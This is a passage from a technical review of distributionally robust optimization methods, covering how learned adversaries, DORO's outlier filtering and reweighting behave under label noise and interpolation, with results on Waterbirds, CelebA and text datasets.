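where $p$ is a setting between 1 and 2. A smaller $p$ brings the objective closer to the true worst case but makes it harder to estimate. With $p=2$ and ten features, halving the error takes about 2,000 times the data. Their one-sided bound is much better. The data are unlikely to make the worst case look too low by more than an amount of order $n^{-1/4}$, whatever the number of features. For a guarantee, that is the direction that counts, though the estimate may still be far too high.

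Their simulations are more favourable than the main theorem. With up to ten features in the toy problem, 500 examples were enough for marginal DRO to have a clearly lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than ERM and free weights. With 50 features, it needed more than 1,000. However, they chose the smoothness limit using a validation set with 100 labels for each of 1,000 inputs, which few real applications could supply. A rough choice may be enough, since marginal DRO did better than free weights across several orders of magnitude of this limit.

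*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* argues that the smoothness limit mainly helps with estimation. With more data, the adversary can follow finer details and again raise the weight of hard examples that form no meaningful group. The paper's own limit is meant to remain in place even with unlimited data.

Marginal DRO also assumes that the correct label for a given recorded input is the same in every group, which group DRO doesn't need to assume. If the label differs between groups, shifts in the inputs cannot represent the change. In data on reoffending, for example, people with the same recorded offence may differ in income or neighbourhood, and these may vary with race. Duchi and colleagues handle this with a second setting, which limits how much such unrecorded factors can change the expected loss at an input. At zero the method is marginal DRO, and as the setting grows it again approaches free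 weights. Because the factors are unrecorded, nobody can estimate the right value from the data, so somebody has to choose it using knowledge of the problem.

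## Whether the weights find groups or noise

In the batch of 20 examples, the parametric adversary favoured the minority because it could not single out the mislabelled example. Whether a real network can single it out depends on what the network has learned by that point in training.

### Random labels in film reviews

Michel and colleagues added noise to BiasedSST by randomizing each training label with a probability between 0 and 0.5. At each level they trained RP-DRO and three free-weight methods (KL, chi-squared and CVaR) five times and measured average test accuracy. At a noise level of 0.1, the free-weight methods' accuracy had fallen from about 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO's had fallen by about 5 points. RP-DRO remained more accurate until 0.5, where every method was at chance.

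With free weights, accuracy in each of the four groups quickly approached 50%. With RP-DRO it also fell in every group, but much more slowly. Michel and colleagues conclude that the free weights are disproportionately large on the noisy examples, which pushes the classifier towards random predictions in all groups.

The size of the budget makes this plausible. With this experiment's KL budget of 1, the adversary can give the mislabeled tenth of the data 69% of the total weight. A model that had learned the task would then be wrong on most of the weighted data, so a model that hedges between the classes does better.

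It is unclear from the paper how many labels were wrong. If the noisy labels were drawn at random in a two-class task, half of them would still be right, so a noise level of 0.1 would mean 5% wrong labels and 0.5 would mean 25%. But every method ended at chance at 0.5, which would be odd with three quarters of the labels right. The result fits better with half of the labels being reversed, which would leave nothing to learn. Free weights could do damage in either case, since even 5% wrong labels can get 56% of the weight.

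The 20-point loss is limited evidence, partly because each method was run at only one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for RP-DRO and a budget of 1 for the others. The paper's main experiments also included a budget of 0.1. At that budget, wrong labels could get at most 26% of the weight, and the free-weight methods might have lost much less.

The other is the choice of checkpoint. Michel and colleagues kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data and reported its average accuracy. This rule can select a nearly random model even when the run also produced a more accurate one, because a model that is right about half the time in every group scores higher under it than one with 90% accuracy on average and 30% on the worst group. The experiment compares only versions of DRO; an ERM curve would have helped to show how much of the damage would occur with any training method.

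### Which reviews get the weight

Michel and colleagues also looked at which examples the adversary gives high weight to without added noise. They stopped an RP-DRO run on BiasedSST after one epoch and ranked the validation reviews separately by the adversary's weight and by the classifier's loss. Positive reviews that begin with "so," made up 26% of the top tenth by weight and 9.2% of the top tenth by loss.

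This group makes up 2.5% of the training data. If it is about as rare in the validation data, it can fill only about a quarter of any tenth of that data, so the 26% means that the adversary must have picked out nearly the whole group. Selecting by loss found only a little over a third of it.

However, the comparison leaves out the other rare group, negative reviews without "so,". The paper prints the ten reviews with the highest losses and describes them as individually difficult, without a common pattern. Yet five are negative reviews without "so," and a sixth is a positive review with it, which means six of the ten belong to groups that together make up about 5% of the data. The adversary's top ten are all positive reviews with "so,". It found one of the two failing groups very precisely, while the ten highest-loss reviews include both groups, along with other reviews. Ten reviews from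 one early checkpoint can't show which method is better, but the 9.2% understates how well the losses find rare groups.

### Precision, recall and noise in images

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests this more systematically on Waterbirds and CelebA. After each epoch, the paper treats the 10% of training images with the highest weights as the predicted minority. *Precision* is the share of these images that belong to the minority, and *recall* is the share of the minority that they include. BR-DRO's precision was consistently well above CVaR's. With a weaker penalty on the adversary's bottleneck, BR-DRO's precision and recall both moved towards CVaR's. This is better evidence for restricting the adversary than a comparison of different algorithms, because only the strength of the restriction changed.

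BR-DRO also ended with higher precision than *Just Train Twice* and similar recall. *Just Train Twice* must therefore have selected more images, since with selections of equal size, higher precision would mean higher recall. Even a perfect adversary would have low precision if it selected a tenth of the data. About 5% of the Waterbirds training images belong to the two rare groups, which limits precision to about 50%. On CelebA the limit is 8.5% if only blond men count as the minority.

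In a separate test, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* mislabels random training images and compares worst-group accuracy across methods. Without this label noise, *Just Train Twice* did about as well as BR-DRO or slightly better. With the noise, BR-DRO clearly outperformed *Just Train Twice*, CVaR and ERM on both datasets.

In an artificial dataset, each point has a core feature that follows the true label, a spurious feature that usually agrees with it, and many random features that let a model memorise individual points. *Just Train Twice* mostly raised the weight of mislabelled points, which its classifier memorised. BR-DRO, whose linear adversary could use only a few features, raised the weight of the minority, and its classifier learned the core feature.

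The paper's explanation is that no function of a few features can separate the wrong labels from the rest. This explanation is incomplete, because such a function can also fail to distinguish a mislabelled majority point from a minority point, as happened with the mislabelled landbirds on land backgrounds. How well a simple adversary avoids noise must also depend on how common the noise is compared with the minority, and on how well the other features reveal it.

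### Why the test on Adult came out differently

On the Adult census data, ARL had no clear advantage over DRO until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Lahoti and colleagues repeated this experiment ten times, measuring performance on test data with the original labels. They conclude that both methods are sensitive to noise because neither distinguishes model errors from label errors.

Part of the difference between these experiments may come from the amount of noise relative to the adversary's budget. Suppose the inputs fully determine the true label, a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, and the model gives the true label a probability of $p$ every time. For $p>\tfrac12$, the wrong labels have the highest losses. If $\varepsilon<\alpha$, CVaR gives them a share $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the weight, and the objective is

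$$-\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\log p-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=1-\varepsilon/\alpha$, as long as that is at least one half. With $\alpha=0.2$ and 5% wrong labels, the model gives the true label a probability of 0.75. It is less confident than ERM, which gives 0.95, but it still makes no errors on clean data. With free weights, noise therefore doesn't reduce accuracy until 10% of the labels are wrong, when $p$ reaches one half and the model's predictions become useless.

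With a KL budget of 1, the same calculation gives a breaking point of about 3.5% wrong labels. The lowest noise level in the BiasedSST experiment was above this, whether it meant 5% or 10% wrong labels, so the free-weight methods had little chance of working there.

The calculation does not explain the result on Adult. With $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR should fail at 10% wrong labels. A chi-squared ball large enough to cover the same groups contains every shift that CVaR allows, so DRO with that ball should fail at 10% or less. Yet DRO performed about as well as ARL until 20%. Perhaps the weights in that implementation were milder than the nominal setting implies. The measure may also hide some of the damage, because AUC does not depend on how confident the model is. The two methods could also have been about equal because ARL was losing performance at the same rate.

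The data and the adversary's inputs probably matter too. Income in Adult is fairly easy to predict from the recorded features, so a linear adversary that also receives the label can find people whose label contradicts their features. An adversary has to learn to recognise sentiment before it can detect a wrong label on a film review, but it can detect the token "so," almost immediately. BiasedSST therefore favours a learned adversary more than Adult does.

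### Why a large adversary stays away from the free weights

RP-DRO's resistance to noise is puzzling, because an adversary as large as the classifier could learn the free weights. Michel and colleagues attribute this resistance to the simultaneous updates of the classifier and adversary, which keep the adversary from learning those weights.

They tested this with a linear classifier and data from two domains, one of them very rare. The adversary was either linear or a small network with two or four hidden units, and it could take extra steps before each classifier step. Worst-group accuracy fell as the adversary took more extra steps, and fell further with the larger adversaries.

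Michel and colleagues' first explanation doesn't fit the linear adversary, which is too simple to reproduce the free weights but also did badly with extra steps. With one step each for the adversary and classifier, training consistently reached the same accuracy on both domains. With 100 adversary steps for each classifier step, it failed to converge. Michel and colleagues describe this linear game as convex-concave, which would mean that any point where both gradients are zero is a solution. The game isn't strictly convex-concave with RP-DRO's exponential weights, because with two examples the weighted loss is an S-shaped function of the adversary's output. Training could therefore reach the solution, but failed to do so when the adversary was optimised too well between classifier steps.

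The earlier example with losses of $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$ on two groups shows how this can happen. Suppose the penalty strength is 0.01, the classifier's step size is 0.1 and $\theta$ starts at 0.51, close to the solution at 0.5. The losses differ by only 0.02, but the adversary's best response puts 88% of the weight on the first group. The classifier's next step takes $\theta$ to 0.43, and nearly all the weight moves to the second group. $\theta$ then keeps jumping back and forth, eventually between about 0.44 and 0.56. If the adversary instead starts from equal weights and takes one gradient step of size 0.1 for each classifier step, $\theta$ settles at 0.5.

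A classifier step size below about 0.02 would also stop the jumping in this example. Slowing the classifier's updates might therefore be another way to stabilise the game, besides limiting the adversary.

The toy experiment shows that the training schedule matters, but it had no wrong labels, so it does not directly test whether a slow adversary avoids noise. That idea is plausible, since networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, which is also why *Just Train Twice* stops its first model early. If it is right, RP-DRO's advantage depends on incomplete optimisation as well as on the adversary's form, and a longer run or a faster adversary could remove it. A plot of the total weight on wrong labels during training would test this, but the paper doesn't include one. BR-DRO depends less on the schedule, because its penalty still applies when the adversary reaches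 its optimum.

### Discarding the hardest examples first

Supporters of free weights propose a simpler remedy, removing the likely errors before the adversary chooses its weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) developed it in *DORO* after finding that DRO did worse than ERM on COMPAS and that its accuracy fluctuated during training. They ruled out a failure of optimisation because the training and test losses meanwhile fell steadily, and suspected outliers instead.

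To check, they trained an ERM model, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. DRO then trained stably and did well. This alone is weak evidence of bad data, because removing the hardest fifth of any dataset should help a method that concentrates on hard examples. Reversing 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset gave stronger evidence, because it hardly affected ERM but made both CVaR and chi-squared DRO much worse and less stable.

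DORO sorts the losses in each batch, discards the highest fraction $\varepsilon$ and applies DRO to what is left. For CVaR, the objective becomes

$$\min_t\Big\{\,t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-t,0)\,\big|\,\ell\text{ is not in the top fraction }\varepsilon\big]\Big\}$$

The discarded examples return for the next pass through the data, so an example that looks like an outlier early on can still count later. In the batch of 20, $\varepsilon=0.05$ removes only the mislabelled example, and the minority examples then have the highest losses of those that remain. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one of the three minority examples is also removed. The number discarded is rounded down, so at $\varepsilon=0.005$ a batch must contain at least 200 examples before any are removed.

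The experiments used 4 overlapping groups on COMPAS and 16 on each of the other datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on the corresponding version of DRO every time, although several of the confidence intervals overlap. The largest gain, for CVaR on CelebA, came with a rise in average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. Training was also steadier with DORO. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs on CelebA was 21.5 points for CVaR, 16.8 for DORO and 8.6 for ERM.

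These results depend on using group labels to choose the checkpoint and the settings. When Zhai and colleagues chose CelebA checkpoints by average accuracy instead, CVaR with DORO had a worst-group accuracy of 45.4%, about the same as ERM's 45.8%. Choosing by DORO's own objective gave 41.3%. Discarding outliers during training therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing a good model afterwards.

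Discarding the examples with the highest loss can also remove the group that needs protection. On CelebA the best value of $\varepsilon$ was 0.005, which Zhai and colleagues take as a guess at the true share of bad examples. That share is about 814 images, and the training set has 1,387 images of blond men. If the hardest images were all of blond men, DORO would ignore more than half of that group. The improvement in worst-group accuracy suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale, but nothing in the method prevents it.

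Zhai and colleagues prove that this ambiguity limits every method that uses only the contaminated data. In their construction, one model has a loss of 0 on most examples and a high loss on a share $\varepsilon$, while another has the same moderate loss on all of them. Let the share be 1%, the high loss 10 and the moderate loss 0.5, with $\alpha=0.1$. If the 1% are real people, the first model has a CVaR of 1 and the second has a CVaR of 0.5, so the second is better. If they are errors, the first model is perfect and the second is worse by 0.5. The training data are identical, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases. A simple or slow adversary can do better only if real groups differ from errors in the way its designers assumed.

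They also prove an upper bound on the true worst-group loss, which is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\sigma$ limits the root-mean-square loss on clean data. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the expression is about $3.0\,\sigma$. A group with a tenth of the data can't have an average loss above $3.2\,\sigma$ in any case, so the guarantee adds very little at these values.

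Neither Michel and colleagues nor *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* included DORO in their comparisons. Their noise experiments show that free weights need some restriction, but not whether a second network protects against noise better than discarding a few examples per batch, which adds almost no computation.

### Later work on contaminated data

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds DORO's filter to a Bayesian form of DRO, discarding the worst-fitting share of the observations before computing the robust objective. Its convergence result assumes that filtering can remove the outliers' destabilising effect, so it doesn't settle whether high losses are a good sign of bad data.

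*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) argues that divergence bounds are a poor starting point because they can amplify the effect of outliers. In its setting, an adversary can inspect the training data and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of it with anything. The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution, which limits how far a second adversary can move the examples. For models that apply a convex Lipschitz loss to a weighted sum of the inputs, training against this second adversary reduces to ordinary training with a penalty on the parameters.

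The training steps must still be computed from contaminated data. For this, Li and colleagues use an algorithm from robust statistics that estimates an average reliably even if some of the points are corrupt. They apply it to weighted averages of the inputs instead of discarding examples by loss. The resulting error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so quartering the corrupted share $\varepsilon$ halves the bound. The number of examples must grow roughly as $d/\varepsilon$, which is about 200,000 for 2,000 input features and 1% corruption, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

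This guarantee covers both contamination and a later shift, but it does not extend to deep networks. The shifts it covers lie in a Wasserstein ball rather than a divergence ball, so raising a rare group's share uses more of the budget the further the group's inputs lie from the rest of the data.

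## Whether reweighting changes a large network

Whichever adversary sets the weights, the weighted loss is an average of the losses on the training examples. If a network fits the training set so well that no example has a loss above 0.001, no choice of weights can raise the average above 0.001. The network is then almost optimal for ERM, group DRO and a learned adversary. Its gradients are also tiny. At a logistic loss of 0.001, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's output has a magnitude of about 0.001. Putting all the weight on the 56 waterbirds on land gives each a weight of 85.6, which raises this magnitude only to 0.086, compared with 0.5 for an unweighted example on which the model is undecided.

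Large networks often reach this point, called *interpolation*. Many parameter settings fit a given training set perfectly, and they can behave very differently on new data. So weights can still matter if they influence which one training finds.

### How weights fade in a linear classifier

The clearest case is a linear classifier on *separable* data, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on its correct side. For an example with margin $z$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$ once $z$ is large. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

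$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log w)}$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting about 5.5 from the margin. Larger parameters always lower the loss on separable data, so the margins grow without limit, and a fixed subtraction eventually makes no difference. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the parameters under gradient descent approaches that of the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Any fixed positive weights lead to the same limit.

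Training with weights can take a very long time to reach the same boundary as training without them. Suppose the data are one negative example at $-1$ and one positive example at $+1$. Without weights, the boundary is at 0. If the negative example has 256 times the weight of the positive one, and the model is trained with exponential loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the boundary is at about 0.80 after 1,000 steps, 0.39 after 100,000 and 0.24 after 10 million.

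Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, bound the distance from the maximum-margin direction after $t$ steps. Up to a constant, it is at most

$$\frac{\log n+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

where $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin, $M$ limits how unequal the weights are, and $p^*$ is a distribution concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator. The bound is smaller when the weights resemble $p^*$, and in a small experiment, raising the weights of examples with small margins did speed up training. An adversary that favours hard examples may therefore bring the model to ERM's solution sooner.

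If the data aren't separable, the weights keep their effect. For example, when two identical inputs have opposite labels and one has three times the weight of the other, a logistic model converges to a probability of 0.75 for the label with more weight, and longer training doesn't change this.

### Measurements on neural networks

Byrd and Lipton tested fixed weights on neural networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They varied the ratio between the two weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly affected the results early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. An L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance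 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reports consistent results on two-dimensional toy data and on CIFAR-10 images with classes of unequal size.

Sagawa and colleagues ran the corresponding test for group DRO, which changes the group weights during training. They trained to convergence with the usual settings, then with an L2 penalty 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA, and finally for only a few epochs. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

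| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The CelebA results match the interpolation argument very well. With the usual settings, both methods fitted practically every training image and had the same worst-group accuracy. With the penalty, their worst-group accuracies differed by 49 points. As on Waterbirds, ERM with the penalty fitted the small group poorly, getting only 40.4% of it right in training, while group DRO got 93.4%.

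The Waterbirds results don't fit so well. Both networks classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO was 17 points better on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this regime, which is hard to reconcile with that gap. However, the loss can be above zero even at perfect accuracy, and the weights may have influenced the network before it fitted every image.

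The gaps in the lower rows are large partly because ERM was run with poor settings. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping point for each method, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Fixed weights that emphasized every group equally reached 88.0% and 83.3%. So even fixed weights can have a large effect once something prevents interpolation.

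Which regularisation works also depends on the model. On MultiNLI, where the text model BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, early stopping helped but a stronger L2 penalty did not. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ERM.

A penalty does not remove all overfitting. On Waterbirds, training accuracy still exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before the adversary compares the losses, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of about 3,500. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

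### A theorem for weights that change

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to a class of methods that includes most forms of DRO. A method belongs to the class if, at each step $t$, it gives each example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, with the weights summing to 1, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. A formula, a group or a second network can determine the weights.

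Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss, where a gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, exactly one combination fits all the labels. Any sequence of weights that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as ERM from the same starting point.

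For example, suppose two inputs of length 1 are at right angles to each other and have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With very small steps, their errors shrink as $e^{-0.9t}$ and $e^{-0.1t}$. At $t=5$, about 1% of the first error and 61% of the second remain, and by $t=100$ both are practically zero. Swapping the weights changes which example the model learns first but not the final model. Weights matter with early stopping because training ends while the model still fits the more heavily weighted example better.

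Zhai and colleagues extend the result to wide networks, which are closely approximated by a linear model because their parameters barely move during training. The outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network at any test input within a bounded region eventually differ by at most a constant times $\text{width}^{-1/4}$. The theorem assumes squared loss, a small learning rate, smooth activation functions, a last layer that starts at zero, and weights on the training examples that converge to positive values.

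They then add an L2 penalty on the distance from the starting parameters. If the regularised network's training error still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ in the limit of large width. A penalty can therefore change the outputs by a large amount only by keeping the training error from becoming small. In a demonstration on six images of handwritten digits with a linear model, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters with no penalty or a weak one. With a penalty a hundred times as strong as the weak one, the three solutions differed and the training loss stayed above zero.

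Zhai and colleagues say the required penalty significantly lowers training performance. Sagawa and colleagues saw a smaller drop in accuracy than this suggests, as their group DRO model still classified 99.1% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. A strong penalty keeps the outputs small, so the loss can remain substantial even when nearly all the predictions are correct.

The results for classification are weaker. For linear models with logistic loss, the weights need only stay above some positive level. If the training error also goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges, the limit is the maximum-margin classifier. No such result exists for wide networks without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. With a penalty, the theorem covers only test inputs that the maximum-margin version of the linearised network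 classifies by a margin above $C(-\log2\epsilon)^{-1/2}$. Reducing the training error from 0.01 to one in a million only about halves this threshold.

### Does the theorem reach a learned adversary?

The theory can still apply when an adversary keeps changing its weights. For squared loss, the result for linear models allows any sequence of weights, provided the training error goes to zero, and the result for regularised wide networks doesn't require the weights to converge. For logistic loss, ARL meets the condition on linear models by construction, since every example keeps at least half its ordinary weight. CVaR does not, because it gives most examples a weight of zero at any moment.

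RP-DRO's weights probably do settle at equal values if the classifier fits everything. When all the losses are close to zero, only the penalty on unequal weights is left in the adversary's objective, and that penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. How soon this happens depends on the temperature. At $\tau=0.01$, a difference of 0.01 between two losses still makes the best weights differ by a factor of 2.7, while at $\tau=1$ they differ by only 1%.

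Xu and colleagues conjecture something similar for a weighting model trained jointly with a classifier, and in their small experiment the learned weights gradually converged to a constant. But their weighting model is trained to lower the loss along with the classifier, while an adversary is trained to raise it, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to DRO.

The better defence of learned adversaries is that people don't train them to the end. Michel and colleagues choose a checkpoint by its loss under the saved adversaries, which is a form of early stopping. The theorem describes only the end of training, not the best model along the way. It also assumes that the training error reaches zero, which an unstable game between two networks may prevent. However, this defence applies equally to group weights and free weights.

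### Losses with heavier tails

Weights fade because the logistic loss falls exponentially. In 2022 Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues proposed a loss that falls only as a power of the margin, roughly as $z^{-\alpha}$. A weight then rescales the margin:

$$w\,z^{-\alpha}=\big(w^{-1/\alpha}z\big)^{-\alpha}$$

Rescaling matters as much for large margins as for small ones. In the two-point example, a weight ratio of 256 and $\alpha=2$ would put the final boundary at 0.6 instead of 0. Zhai and colleagues show that the approach also works when the weights change, provided they converge to positive values. The guarantee is for linear classifiers. A boundary that responds to the weights helps only if the weights are good.

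Another option is to adjust the model's outputs during training so that rare classes or groups need larger margins. According to Zhai and colleagues, adding a constant to an output affects only how training proceeds, while multiplying it by a constant changes the final classifier. This follows from the same algebra, because with an exponential loss, adding a constant to the margin is the same as multiplying the loss by a weight.

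### Removing examples instead of weighting them

The maximum-margin classifier must place every training example on the correct side of the boundary and at least the same minimum distance from it, even if the example has a tiny positive weight. Removing an example lifts this requirement. *Subsampling* removes examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

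*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with artificial data. Each example has a feature that determines the label, a stronger shortcut feature that usually agrees with the label, and 1,200 noise features. ERM uses the shortcut for the majority and the noise features to memorise the minority. After subsampling, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and the model learns the right feature. Reweighting the groups also works, but only with careful early stopping, because worst-group accuracy falls as training continues.

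Sagawa and others found the same contrast on real images in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). Making the model larger increased worst-group error with reweighting and reduced it with subsampling. On CelebA, a large model with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small model with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same.

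With early stopping, the difference between subsampling and reweighting mostly disappears. Idrissi and colleagues chose each model's stopping point and settings by worst-group validation accuracy. Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with subsampled groups and 78.4% with reweighted ones. Subsampling was still about seven times as fast as group DRO and less sensitive to the strength of regularisation. But it requires group labels and discards most of the data, which is a serious problem when the smallest group has only a handful of examples.

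### Retraining only the last layer

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023, starts from a network trained by ERM and retrains only its last layer, using a small dataset with groups of equal size. The idea is that the network has already learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, and that only its last layer relies too much on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on examples that the network has not trained on. This avoids the interpolation problem, because the network still makes mistakes on new examples from the rare groups.

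In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained small image networks from random starting parameters, mostly on 800 images with only eight in each rare group. They then applied DFR and group DRO to the trained networks, reusing the training images instead of adding new ones. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of DFR's balanced images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label and two rare groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

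DFR did much better on microscope images of ovarian follicles, raising worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. The network had initially classified only 81.6% of the balanced images in this dataset correctly. Delzer and Bender see this as support for their explanation, but the dataset also had 93 images per group instead of eight, which could account for much of the improvement. On one version of their tumour dataset, DFR gained 18 points even though the original network had fitted every training image.

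Group DRO's results are harder to reconcile with a strong form of the interpolation argument. In seven of the nine experiments, the original network had perfect training accuracy, yet group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in all seven, by more than 30 points in five of them. It used strong weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every step, and often ran for hundreds of epochs, so it could gradually move a network away from its original fit. Delzer and Bender did not run ERM with the same weight decay, but in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a strong penalty without group weights lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender's exact figures are unreliable because they usually had only two validation images from each rare group for choosing a model.

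### Fine-tuned pretrained models

The networks in Delzer and Bender's study were not pretrained, whereas most people now fine-tune a pretrained model. Fine-tuned models can interpolate their training data, which is the theory's main condition. The ResNet-50 and BERT models that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence reached at least 99% training accuracy even on their worst groups.

Pretrained networks don't meet the theory's other conditions. They have ordinary widths, and people usually train them with cross-entropy, for which no theorem covers wide networks without a penalty. The theory also requires the network to stay close to its linear approximation, and fine-tuning may change the features too much for that. People commonly fine-tune BERT for only a few epochs, so training often stops long before the limit that the theorems describe. The 17-point difference on Waterbirds suggests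 that the weights can matter even after a pretrained network has fitted all the training data. The theory is therefore a good explanation of why DRO often fails without regularisation, but it doesn't prove that reweighting a pretrained model is useless.

Pretraining also changes the starting parameters, which matter in the theory. In the linear case, the final model depends on those parameters and on the training inputs and labels, but not on how the examples are weighted. Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest improving robustness with better pretraining and more data, and both would help ERM as much as DRO.

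The objection is weaker when only the last layer is trained. ResNet-50's last layer receives 2,048 features, fewer than the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, so the inputs cannot be linearly independent and the model may be unable to fit every label. The objection is also weaker for language models trained on large collections of text. Many different words can follow the same beginning, and a model trained on each passage only about once is unlikely to memorise it, so the losses stay well above zero and the weights keep affecting the model throughout training. Fine-tuning the same model for many passes over a few hundred examples comes much closer to the theory's conditions.

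## How large the gains are under equal conditions

With early stopping or a strong penalty, an adversary's weights can change a large network, so experiments can measure how much each kind of adversary helps. The best direct evidence comes from the RP-DRO and BR-DRO papers, which each compare their own method with free weights and group weights. However, the two papers select their final models differently, and this choice affects the results more than most differences between adversaries do.

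### RP-DRO and free weights

Michel and colleagues trained every method five times. The classifier was a small recurrent network for BiasedSST, BERT for FDCL18, and a pre-trained ResNet-50 for the two image datasets. Only group DRO used group labels in training and model selection. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent with its standard deviation over the runs, and average accuracy in brackets.

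| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 ± 1.0 (95.1) | 19.6 ± 7.0 (81.6) | 68.3 ± 2.0 (89.2) | 40.3 ± 2.3 (95.9) |
| Free weights, CVaR | 24.4 ± 6.8 (89.0) | 11.2 ± 7.6 (69.2) | 44.7 ± 14.3 (71.9) | 36.0 ± 7.5 (94.6) |
| Free weights, chi-squared | 4.7 ± 1.6 (95.1) | 15.7 ± 2.6 (81.6) | 68.5 ± 0.7 (89.6) | 41.8 ± 2.0 (95.9) |
| Free weights, KL | 28.1 ± 2.2 (92.5) | 17.5 ± 6.4 (81.2) | 72.2 ± 1.0 (90.5) | 43.3 ± 3.6 (95.7) |
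| P-DRO | 35.0 ± 9.4 (84.2) | 30.3 ± 10.1 (79.9) | – | – |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 ± 7.3 (86.6) | 53.5 ± 1.7 (76.6) | 73.5 ± 3.0 (90.2) | 55.8 ± 9.2 (93.1) |
| Group DRO | 67.7 ± 3.0 (77.9) | 55.2 ± 4.0 (72.4) | 85.6 ± 1.0 (89.1) | 89.2 ± 0.9 (92.6) |

Among the methods without group labels, RP-DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. It closes 74% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on BiasedSST and 95% on FDCL18, but about 30% on the two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Free weights with a KL bound close 40% of the gap on BiasedSST, 23% on Waterbirds and 6% on CelebA, and do slightly worse than ERM on FDCL18.

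RP-DRO's lead over KL weights is clear on both text datasets. On CelebA the lead is 12.5 points, or nearly three standard errors, although its results varied a lot between runs. On Waterbirds the lead is 1.3 points, less than one standard error, so this result gives no reason to prefer the learned adversary.

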